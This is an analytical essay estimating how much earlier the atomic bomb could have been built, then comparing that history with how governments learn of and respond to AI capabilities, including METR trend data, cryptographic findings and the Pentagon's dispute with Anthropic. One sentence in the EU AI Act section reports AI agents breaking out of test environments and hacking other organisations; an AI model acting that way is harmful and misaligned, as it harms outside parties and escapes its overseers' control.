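The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Some who worked on it believed an earlier decision in Washington would have produced a bomb while Germany was still fighting. The usual estimate of the time lost is about a year, but it is rarely supported by a calculation.

### Estimates by participants and historians

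The physicist John Wheeler, who had written the 1939 paper on fission with Niels Bohr, worked during the war on the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Nautilus' *Haunted by His Brother, He Revolutionized Physics* quotes his 1998 memoir, in which he argued that 15 million people would have survived if the bomb project had begun and ended a year earlier. One of them was his brother Joe, who died fighting in Italy in October 1944. Wheeler blamed himself, so he was hardly a neutral judge. He also assumed that starting the project a year earlier would have meant finishing it a year earlier.

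Alex Wellerstein, who had no such personal stake, made much the same assumption in 2013. He suggested that the first test might have come in July 1944 if the Americans had decided in 1940 instead of 1941 that a bomb was worth pursuing seriously.

Szilard complained of two idle periods, one before the spring of 1940 and one after that June, totalling about fifteen months. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he also blamed secrecy within the project. Harold Urey, who was working on isotope separation, had orders not to discuss with Szilard and Fermi whether uranium-235 could be produced in quantity. As a result, Szilard wrote, they "failed to put two and two together", and no American physicist could tell the government that a bomb needed only as much uranium-235 as it was practicable to produce. He had fought the officials over all of this, and had every reason to think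 the delay was serious. But idle months in one laboratory delay a bomb only if the rest of the work has to wait for that laboratory.

Eugene Wigner compared dealing with the Uranium Committee to "swimming in syrup". In a mid-1960s interview in the oral-history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project, he said that Szilard had been right to fear red tape, though Wigner himself had pressed for telling the government. In the Nuclear Museum's *Eugene Wigner’s Interview (1986)*, he estimated a different delay, saying that the Hanford reactors could probably have been ready nine months sooner. He blamed Du Pont, the chemical company that built them, because it had to learn reactor physics as it went and sent every drawing to Chicago for review.

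Wigner had led the Chicago design group and strongly objected to Du Pont's role. He probably overestimated the loss, because the company's caution also saved time. Its engineers had added about a third more fuel channels than the physicists wanted. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, xenon produced by fission absorbed so many neutrons that the reactor shut down. It needed the extra channels to run at full power.

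Arthur Compton's figures are a forecast from May 1941, made before anyone could look back on a delay. He was asking for more money, which gave him a reason to make the results look close. His *Report of the Uranium Committee* counted forward from the first chain reaction, estimating, for example, that radioactive weapons would take at least another twelve months. Its method was still better than that of the later estimates, because it took into account what each result depended on.

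### What an earlier decision could bring forward

Ord mapped everything an atomic bomb required. The map joins some items with "and", since a plutonium bomb needs both a reactor and a way to extract the plutonium, and others with "or", since either uranium-235 or plutonium will do. It does not show the order of the steps or how long each one took, and both are needed to estimate the time lost.

If a step takes a time $d$ and depends on government money, it finishes at

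$$F = d + \max(D,\ F_1,\ F_2,\ \dots)$$

where $D$ is the date the money arrives and $F_1$, $F_2$ and so on are the dates when the steps before it finish. Where there are alternative routes, the fastest one sets the date of the bomb. An earlier decision helps only as long as the money is the last thing to arrive.

Suppose a pilot plant takes twelve months to build, and construction cannot start until a laboratory result arrives in month 10. If the money comes in month 15, the plant is ready in month 27. If the money comes a year earlier, in month 3, the builders still have to wait for the result, so the plant is ready in month 22, only five months sooner.

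The four-month wait for the $6,000 delayed the bomb only if faster payment would also have brought the later steps forward. With prompt payment, Fermi might have measured carbon's neutron absorption by early 1940. But the contract for the next stage took effect only in November 1940, so an earlier result could easily have been followed by a longer wait for the next grant.

Szilard had wanted to shorten the sequence itself. In July 1939 he urged Fermi not to spend time measuring each nuclear constant in detail, but to gather enough graphite and uranium to approach a chain reaction directly. Fermi was unenthusiastic. In October Szilard advised Briggs to wait for the carbon measurement, but he still wanted preparations to begin. He suggested finding out how to turn uranium oxide into metal and getting companies to promise materials. Those preparations would have cost little, and an interested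 government could have started them in 1939.

### Spending before and after commitment

Ord dates the major American commitment to September 1942. Citing the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, he puts spending at about $15 million in the three years before it and $1.8 billion in the three years after, a 120-fold increase. Smyth gives a figure of $300,000 for projects approved by November 1941, which suggests that most of the $15 million was spent after that date.

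| Period | Government money | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 1939 to November 1941 | $300,000 (approved) | $12,000 |
| November 1941 to September 1942 | About $14.7 million | $1.5 million |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | $1.8 billion | $50 million |

About 98% of the uranium funding in the first three years came in the last ten months. Before that, uranium was a minor item even by the standards of war research. Smyth mentions a relatively small and obviously less important project in another section that had received $136,000 by November 1941, nearly half as much as all the uranium work.

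The government could have afforded $1.5 million a month in 1940, but it could not have usefully spent $50 million a month, because most of that money went into factories that nobody yet knew how to design. Ord notes that construction was 89% of the cost of gaseous diffusion. An earlier decision would have sped up the cheap research first, and the factories only once that research had produced designs to build.

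There was much less time to gain after September 1942. General Groves later testified that Secretary Stimson had told him to save even a single day if he could.

### Commitment in mid-1940

For the United States to have committed to a bomb by 1 July 1940, someone in Washington would have had to read the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and believe it, or do the same calculation, because the Uranium Committee was then thinking about reactors. Even so, according to the official account's *Statement Of The Problem*, physicists could describe the problem fairly clearly by that summer but could not say whether a chain reaction was possible.

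The table shows which steps extra money could have hurried. It treats early 1941 as 1 March.

| Step | When it happened | Gain from money in mid-1940 | Gain from money in early 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring carbon's neutron absorption | May 1940 | None, already done | None, already done |
| Measuring uranium-235's fast-neutron cross section | Rough values in 1941 | Some months, given separated samples | Little |
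| Isolating plutonium and showing that it splits | Early 1941 to summer 1941 | A few months, given more cyclotron time | Little |
| Chain reaction in graphite | December 1942 | About 14 months | About 8 months |
| Choosing separation methods | 1942 | Uncertain | Some months |
| Building the plants | From February 1943 | Only as much as the research gained | Only as much as the research gained |

Popp and colleagues think a well-funded, well-organised programme could have done the research before the summer of 1942 in much less than three years. Small groups had done most of it on their own initiative. They point out that Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days. Their subject is whether Germany could have built a bomb, so they don't estimate how many months the Americans could have saved. They are probably right that the research took longer than necessary, but the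 memorandum is a weak example. Frisch and Peierls could write it quickly because they guessed the cross section. Measurements and the production of pure materials take longer.

The first chain reaction is the best basis for an estimate. Smyth explains that physicists could have calculated the best arrangement of uranium and graphite if they had known every cross section exactly. They did not, so they built a series of trial piles, which needed tons of graphite and uranium of a purity that industry did not yet supply. Once the all-out effort began in December 1941, Fermi's group needed just under a year to achieve a chain reaction. Starting from scratch in July 1940, it might have taken 15 months and succeeded in October 1941, 14 months earlier than it did.

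The later steps on the plutonium route followed from the chain reaction. Wigner recalled that his group sent the Hanford design for typing about a week after it. Popp and colleagues date the purchase of land to February 1943, the first reactor's start-up to late September 1944 and the first shipments of plutonium to about February 1945. Without the delay, if each step had still taken as long as it did, the first test would have come in May 1944.

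An earlier reactor would have revealed a problem with plutonium sooner, but solving it would still have taken months. The planners had hoped to use the simplest kind of bomb, a gun that fires two pieces of plutonium together. But plutonium made in a reactor gives off stray neutrons that would set off a weak reaction too soon, as Groves explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. Physicists could discover this only after a reactor had made enough plutonium to test. Los Alamos then had to develop implosion instead, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, and at the end of 1944 Groves reported that unsolved difficulties had ended his hopes of having it by late spring.

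### The risk of backing the wrong method

A programme started in 1940 would have gained 14 months only if it had gone as smoothly as the real one. It might not have, mainly because officials would have had to choose methods before anyone knew enough to choose well.

They would very likely have chosen the wrong method for separating uranium-235. Urey began work on the centrifuge under a Navy contract in the autumn of 1940, but Groves dropped it in late 1943. Frisch and Peierls had favoured thermal diffusion, which at Oak Ridge only raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to 0.86% before other plants enriched it further. The MAUD Committee preferred gaseous diffusion and rejected the electromagnetic method, but trouble making the barriers meant that the American diffusion plant received no gas until January 1945. The electromagnetic plant had started production in November 1943, though very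 inefficiently at first.

Small teams made the centrifuge work after the war, with about 50 times the efficiency of the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams failed because they settled too early on a basic design and only adjusted its details. A crash programme in 1940 would have put them under even more pressure to settle early.

James Conant still faced this problem in May 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum, he could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on every method at once, in what he called a "Napoleonic" programme, or pick one and perhaps get no bomb at all. Suppose that each of his five methods had a one-in-three chance of working in time, and that their chances were independent. Picking one gives a 33% chance of a bomb, while trying all five gives

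$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

A government that commits early can protect itself against choosing the wrong method, but only by funding nearly all of them. The argument applies less to plutonium, because the Uranium Committee already wanted a graphite reactor, and money for one in 1940 would have gone towards a method that worked.

The effect of an earlier start on industry is harder to judge. Du Pont had to hire more than 94,000 people at Hanford to keep an average of 22,500 at work, and the project borrowed over 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the electromagnetic plant's magnet coils. In 1940 millions of Americans were out of work and metals were easier to get, but the country was at peace, so the project would have had no wartime priority rating and probably more trouble with Congress.

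### A defensible range

A programme begun in July 1940 would probably have lost some of its lead to over-optimistic planning, the wrong separation methods and arguments over money. The heads of the American programme knew far more in May 1942 than anyone had in 1940, yet they informally predicted six bombs by July 1944, which was more than a year too early. The delay from such setbacks can't be calculated exactly, but eight months seems a reasonable allowance if they were severe. That leaves a gain of 6 to 14 months, and a first test between May 1944 and January 1945.

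A commitment in March 1941, nine and a half months before the all-out effort began, would have saved less time. Berkeley had just isolated plutonium, and the British were already studying a bomb. If the chain reaction had then taken 13 months, it would have come in April 1942, eight months earlier than it did. Physicists had less left to discover by then, so subtracting up to four months for setbacks is probably enough. That leaves a gain of 4 to 8 months, with a first test between November 1944 and March 1945.

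The one-year loss that Wheeler and Wellerstein suggest is therefore possible if we assume a decision in mid-1940, though it is near the top of the range. A year is too long if we assume a decision in early 1941.

### Lives saved and a bomb on Germany

Although every date in these ranges falls before the German surrender, the United States might not have bombed Germany to end the war sooner. Makhijani (2025) writes in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* that American planners dropped Germany as a target in May 1943. The Military Policy Committee, which Bush headed, thought Germany too risky a target, according to an article on the site of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. One worry was that German scientists might learn from a bomb that failed to explode. But the committee decided this when a bomb was still two years away, and it might have decided differently if one had been ready while Allied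 armies were stuck in Italy.

The first bombs would also have come slowly. By mid-August 1945 Oak Ridge had produced only enough uranium for one bomb, and Hanford could not supply plutonium for a bomb every ten days until the end of that year. Nobody knows whether one or two bombs would have made Hitler's government surrender.

Wheeler's estimate of 15 million lives saved depends on all of this, and on Japan surrendering early. He would also have had to subtract the people the bombs killed. It is doubtful that an earlier bomb would have saved even his brother Joe. A gain of nine months would have put the first test in October 1944, the month Joe died. The full 14 months would have put it in May 1944, leaving the United States five months before his death to make a bomb for use, decide to drop it on Germany and force a surrender.

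## Whether states learn of AI capability as they learned of fission

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually draw on the Cold War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. It sorts them into four groups, three of which cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety regulation. For the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, it cites only Katja Grace's work on Szilard, Ord's report, and a paper by Zaidi and Dafoe that is largely about postwar plans for international control.

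These studies could support an argument about awareness, the stage at which someone has told officials what a technology might do. Experts saw that a bomb was possible before officials did, secrecy hid the evidence, and a short assessment by the right people changed officials' minds. If AI is similar, governments will learn late what it can do, and a good memorandum could save them months. Ord does not draw this conclusion. His explicit lesson for AI is that secrets leak. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects rivals to get key ideas within about two months to two years, so work on safety cannot wait until the end. He also warns that new technologies such as AI are not weapons, and that companies may develop them instead of national programmes.

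If awareness means only knowing that AI matters, there is little lag to explain. More than a billion people use AI, and ministers can try it themselves, which they could not do with a chain reaction in 1940. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices credited AI with "the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution".

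However, officials can overlook public information. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the German project does not appear to have noticed, though it badly needed the figure. A chatbot is much harder to overlook than a journal article, but its users see only what the company has released. The comparison with fission is therefore most useful for the narrower question of how soon officials learn what the newest models can do while only the developers have access to them.

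### Whether AI has a critical mass

The critical mass was useful to officials because physics determines it, and anyone who knew the figure could judge whether an aircraft could carry a bomb. Physicists who had not shared their work could also reach similar answers, as the British estimate of 11 kilograms and the Soviet estimate of 10 show.

Nobody has such a figure for AI. Some researchers compare the chips that train AI models with fissile material, because both are physical goods that a government could control. But no known number of chips separates a harmless model from a dangerous one. Hatz also reports the objections that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

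The closest candidate for an AI counterpart to the fission chain reaction is the point at which AI speeds up AI research so much that the process sustains itself. In a crude model, each round of improvement leads to another $k$ times as large, like the generations of neutrons in Joliot-Curie's copper spheres. If $k$ is 0.5, the process dies out after the total improvement approaches twice the original. If $k$ is 1, the total reaches twice the original after one further round and keeps growing. A developer who measured a doubling could not tell from that alone which process was under way. Joliot-Curie's team could tell because it had a reliable theory linking $k$ to the neutron count, but AI researchers have no comparably reliable theory.

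### What a trend in task length can tell an official

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, based on how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

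METR's graph of this trend already does part of the job of a warning memorandum. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. But Frisch and Peierls told officials that a particular weapon was possible. A trend gives only a date for whatever task length the reader chooses. If $H$ is that length in hours, and the trend continues from 27 hours, the wait is

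$$t = 3.6 \times \log_2\frac{H}{27}\ \text{months}$$

A working month, about 160 hours, would be roughly nine months away. The formula does not show at what length a model becomes dangerous, so an official would have to get that threshold from another source.

Measurement errors matter less for a trend than for a critical mass. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about four months of progress at the present rate of doubling. An error of the same size in the cross section of uranium-235 would have changed the memorandum's estimate of the critical mass twelvefold, enough to make a practical bomb seem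 impractical.

A more serious problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both horizons grew equally fast, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, but Naam argues that the gap is widening. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

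In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more generally that AI has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. The bomb's improvement over TNT also depended on the measure used. By Ord's figures, plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT per kilogram, but explosive power per dollar did not jump at all. Officials did not have to decide how much better the bomb was, because they could use the critical mass to judge whether it was feasible.

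An official who followed the trend in November 2026 would have had good reason to expect progress in codebreaking, which is mathematics whose answers a computer can often check. The trend could not have shown which codes, if any, were at risk, because someone had to try to break them to find out.

### How the cryptographic findings reached officials

In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers had found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government.

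The government had made its own announcement three days earlier, when the NSA and the two other agencies disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer encryption faster (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

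The table sets these dates beside the news that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible.

| Who learned | Uranium-235 bomb | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The experts who found it | February to March 1940 | "Recent months" of 2026, exact dates secret |
| Their own government | March 1940 | Before 2 December 2026 |
| Officials of a close ally able to act on it | July 1941, when Bush received the MAUD draft | By 3 December 2026 |
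| The public | August 1945 | 2 December 2026, without the details |

Nobody outside the companies and the governments can check how promptly the companies reported, because they are withholding the discovery dates. But the news probably reached London much faster than the British estimate had reached Bush. It also reached people who could judge it, since the NSA has its own cryptographers, whereas Tizard and Briggs had to rely on outside physicists. An attack on a code is also easier to check than a critical mass was in 1940, because a mathematician with the method can work through it without waiting for a sample of uranium-235.

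Officials had also been preparing for a similar threat. In June President Trump had signed an order to speed up the switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and the same switch protects against the new weaknesses. The companies' news therefore made a known problem more urgent, whereas the memorandum described a weapon that British officials had been close to dismissing.

For these reasons, cryptography is a favourable case. Researchers with an equally important finding about, say, AI that automates AI research would have no obvious agency to tell, and officials would have much more trouble verifying it.

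The episode also reverses part of the fission story, in which university physicists knew about the bomb in 1940 before the government did. In 2026 experts at two companies knew first, followed by the government and only later by most university cryptographers. One of these cryptographers, Edoardo Persichetti, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and had surprised him. Anthropic had published unrelated research on the newer encryption standards two days before the warning, which made it harder for outsiders to work out what the officials meant. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk.

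Companies hold the strongest AI models, which affects how governments learn what those models can do. Szilard needed the government's $6,000, so he had good reason to explain his work to officials. Anthropic and OpenAI did not need public money to discover what their models could do, and officials heard about the weaknesses because the companies had chosen to test for them. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, and officials can test any released model themselves, whereas nobody could test an atomic bomb before one existed. But these weaknesses came from unreleased models, so tests of released ones might well have missed them.

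By announcing that some current cryptography has weaknesses, officials also told rival states that a search for them would succeed. In his history, Ord considers the mere fact that a bomb was feasible one of the most important secrets of the war, because a government that knew it could spend heavily without fear of finding nothing. The companies reply that AI is advancing quickly outside America too, and that holding back legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. They may be right, but the British and American governments avoided this problem in 1941 by telling the public nothing.

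### What Anthropic withheld

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, to study how fast the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

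The public can see this conclusion, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Szilard had wanted to keep Fermi's graphite measurement out of print for much the same reason, though he was worried about Germany rather than commercial competitors.

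The redactions keep the evidence from most legislators, foreign governments and the academics who advise them, though Anthropic can still show it to officials and had already shared its cryptographic findings with them. Those without access have to trust METR's account of the result, much as Churchill trusted Cherwell's. METR is at least a more independent source than Anthropic. It took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions.

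Anthropic's report on its own risks shows more directly how secrecy can mislead an official. The public version, released in August, said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date. Until then, an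 official with only the public report would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was that the speed-up was below a factor of two.

Redaction can also give secrets away. Ord recounts that the first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the effect that shut down the first Hanford reactor. The Americans removed the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the subject was important. METR had a similar difficulty, finding some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

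But full access would not have settled the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. The benchmark results in Bot Mutiny, for example, depended on which developers' models were included. Scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls could name the experiment that would resolve their main uncertainty, but METR could not find an equally decisive test despite months of access.

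### Disagreement about what the evidence means

In 1939, Tizard all but dismissed a uranium bomb while Szilard was already raising the alarm about one. Governments had to form a view while the experts still disagreed, as they do now with AI. Hatz lists the lack of agreement about AI's risks among the main objections to the comparison, since the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about nuclear risks. But 1945 is the wrong date to use when studying how governments became aware of what a technology could do.

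The objection is stronger when it concerns the technology's effects. Physicists argued about whether anyone could build a bomb, but hardly about whether a working one would be destructive. In 1941 the British and American reviews differed about fivefold on how much damage a kilogram of uranium would do, but both described an extraordinarily powerful weapon. AI experts, however, can examine the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous at all.

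They disagree less when the harm is specific. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Officials can also reach a firm view of this kind of danger and warn others about it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years.

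METR's assessment of Anthropic had a more divided reception. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward their forecasts of when AI would outperform the best human researchers, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of them had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and now they all expected it in 2027. This is good evidence that an authoritative estimate can change minds quickly, but these forecasters already took the danger seriously. Less than two weeks later, Naam argued from company data that such forecasts were far too aggressive. An official who read both would have had two conflicting, well-informed assessments. Churchill's decision was easier because Cherwell and the MAUD Committee both favoured going ahead.

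### Which delays are alike

Governments could see that AI was important in general by watching their own citizens use it, so the fission case is a poor guide to how they learned that. It is a better guide to the period when a developer has found a capability in an unreleased model and officials have not yet heard about it. Then a government depends on a few people deciding to write to it, as Britain did in March 1940. In the case of AI, those people work for companies that have commercial reasons to keep their findings from competitors.

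The history also shows that officials can be well informed and still miss what matters. In May 1941 Compton's committee answered Bush's broad question about uranium with a competent report that was mostly about reactors. A government that asks how fast AI is improving will likewise get a competent answer about the length of tasks that models can complete. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses by asking a more specific question, whether their models could break particular kinds of mathematics. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, officials could read every METR report and still be as badly placed as Briggs was in 1940, when plenty of research was under way but nobody was working on the question that mattered.

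## Whether states act on AI as they acted on fission

In 1941 a government had to act to get an atomic bomb, because nobody else would pay for a separation plant. When Churchill and Roosevelt chose to go ahead, they also decided who would own the work and what it was for. AI becomes available even if a government does nothing, because companies pay for the research and sell the results. Officials who recognise what AI can do therefore face no single decision. They can buy it, regulate it, restrict who gets it, try to stop it, or do several of these at once.

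### Private money and general uses

Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. They also argue that AI lacks the firm line between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. A power station can run without anyone making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, but a model that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

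The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was less firm in 1941, when a reactor could also make plutonium for a bomb. The war kept the decision simple because power stations could wait, as the MAUD Committee advised, and the urgent question was whether to build a weapon. AI's civilian uses came first and already earn money, and a defence ministry is one customer among many.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), but so far the Commission has only asked for information. The Act exempts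 research, and lawyers question whether it covers incidents during testing. A similar research exemption would have covered nearly all the uranium work before 1942.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

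Cappelletti describes the ban as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. AI has no equivalent of critical mass, so officials would have to argue over which models qualified.

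The Pentagon wanted to buy AI from Anthropic, but the two quarrelled over how the Pentagon could use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

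In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would exclude the company as a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

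The court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. General Groves had no such dispute, because the government owned the bombs and the plants that made them.

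| Response | Example | What the government controls | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Manhattan Project | Research, factories and weapon | No American AI project of this kind by mid-year |
| Buy | Pentagon contract with Anthropic | Its own use, within the seller's terms | In court |
| Regulate | EU AI Act | How companies manage risk | Requests for information |
| Restrict | American export controls | Who can obtain the technology | Looser by May than in 2024 |
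| Stop | Sanders and Casar's bill | Whether the most advanced work happens | Unlikely to pass |

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April 2024, predicted that June that the American government would eventually make one large decision about AI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that he launched his essays alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities. He therefore had a financial stake in AGI's arrival.

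*IV. The Project*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The essay suggested that the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and so would not have to mean nationalisation.

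Aschenbrenner based this partly on the history of the bomb. He writes that most scientists came to believe a bomb was close, and that the government then saw an emergency. But Bush took the British figures to Roosevelt without waiting for most physicists to agree, and the two men restricted policy matters to six people. Aschenbrenner also dates the British conclusion to March 1941, four months too early. If AI followed the real history, a project could start without the broad agreement he expected, and might not start even with it.

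Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reports that by 21 May 2026 most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on course, but the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and export controls had loosened. *How did Leopold do?* also puts the government's response behind schedule, although US-China competition had intensified as he predicted. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks the government project as open, since its deadline has not passed. A commission that advises Congress on China has formally recommended such a project, a "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025).

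The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic counts somewhat against the forecast. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was the closest the government came to a takeover, but he wanted freer use of an existing model, not control over the development of the next one. A government preparing to merge the leading AI companies would also be unlikely to ban one of them from federal work. A serious enough incident could still change the government's mind before the end of 2028.

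*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* asks which hard step in AI development the United States could keep China from repeating. For the bomb, the hard step was producing fissile material. The essay rules out the software that helps a model work through long tasks, because a few engineers at the author's start-up built a good version in a few months. Advanced chips are a better candidate, but a government can restrict their export without running an AI laboratory.

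### Racing an opponent who was not racing

Aschenbrenner's project is meant to win a race with China. Two years before his essay, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield argued that the atomic scientists had made a tragic mistake in thinking they were in a race. They pressed for a bomb because they thought Hitler might get one first, but Germany never started a serious attempt to build one. Belfield thinks they mainly sped up the arrival of nuclear weapons, perhaps by a decade, because the United States would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime.

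His second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and the United States hurried to build its own. A new estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield fears that AI researchers will come to believe in a similar "AGI gap" and support a national sprint. He estimated that a sprint would cost about $84 billion a year if it took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. If the rival was not sprinting, the sprint would mainly reduce the time available to make AI safe.

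Belfield gives Einstein's letter too much credit, since it produced only a committee and $6,000, and the British estimate did far more to change American policy. But that estimate still supports Belfield's argument, because scientists wrote it too and Cherwell presented it to Churchill partly as a race. The Soviet response also supports the argument. The Americans had raced against Germany, which was not trying to build a bomb, and this led the Soviet Union to begin a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

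One reply is that the fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and the German army had a uranium programme from the first month of the war. Belfield largely accepts this, and thinks the scientists were arguably right to want a deterrent. The Allies' later conduct is easier to criticise. They made little effort to check on the German programme until late 1943, and when it became fairly clear in 1944 that there was no German bomb, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Allied project for that reason.

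Suppose $q$ is the chance that a rival is sprinting, $L$ the loss if it finishes first, and $H$ the harm done by sprinting oneself. A sprint makes sense only if

$$qL > H$$

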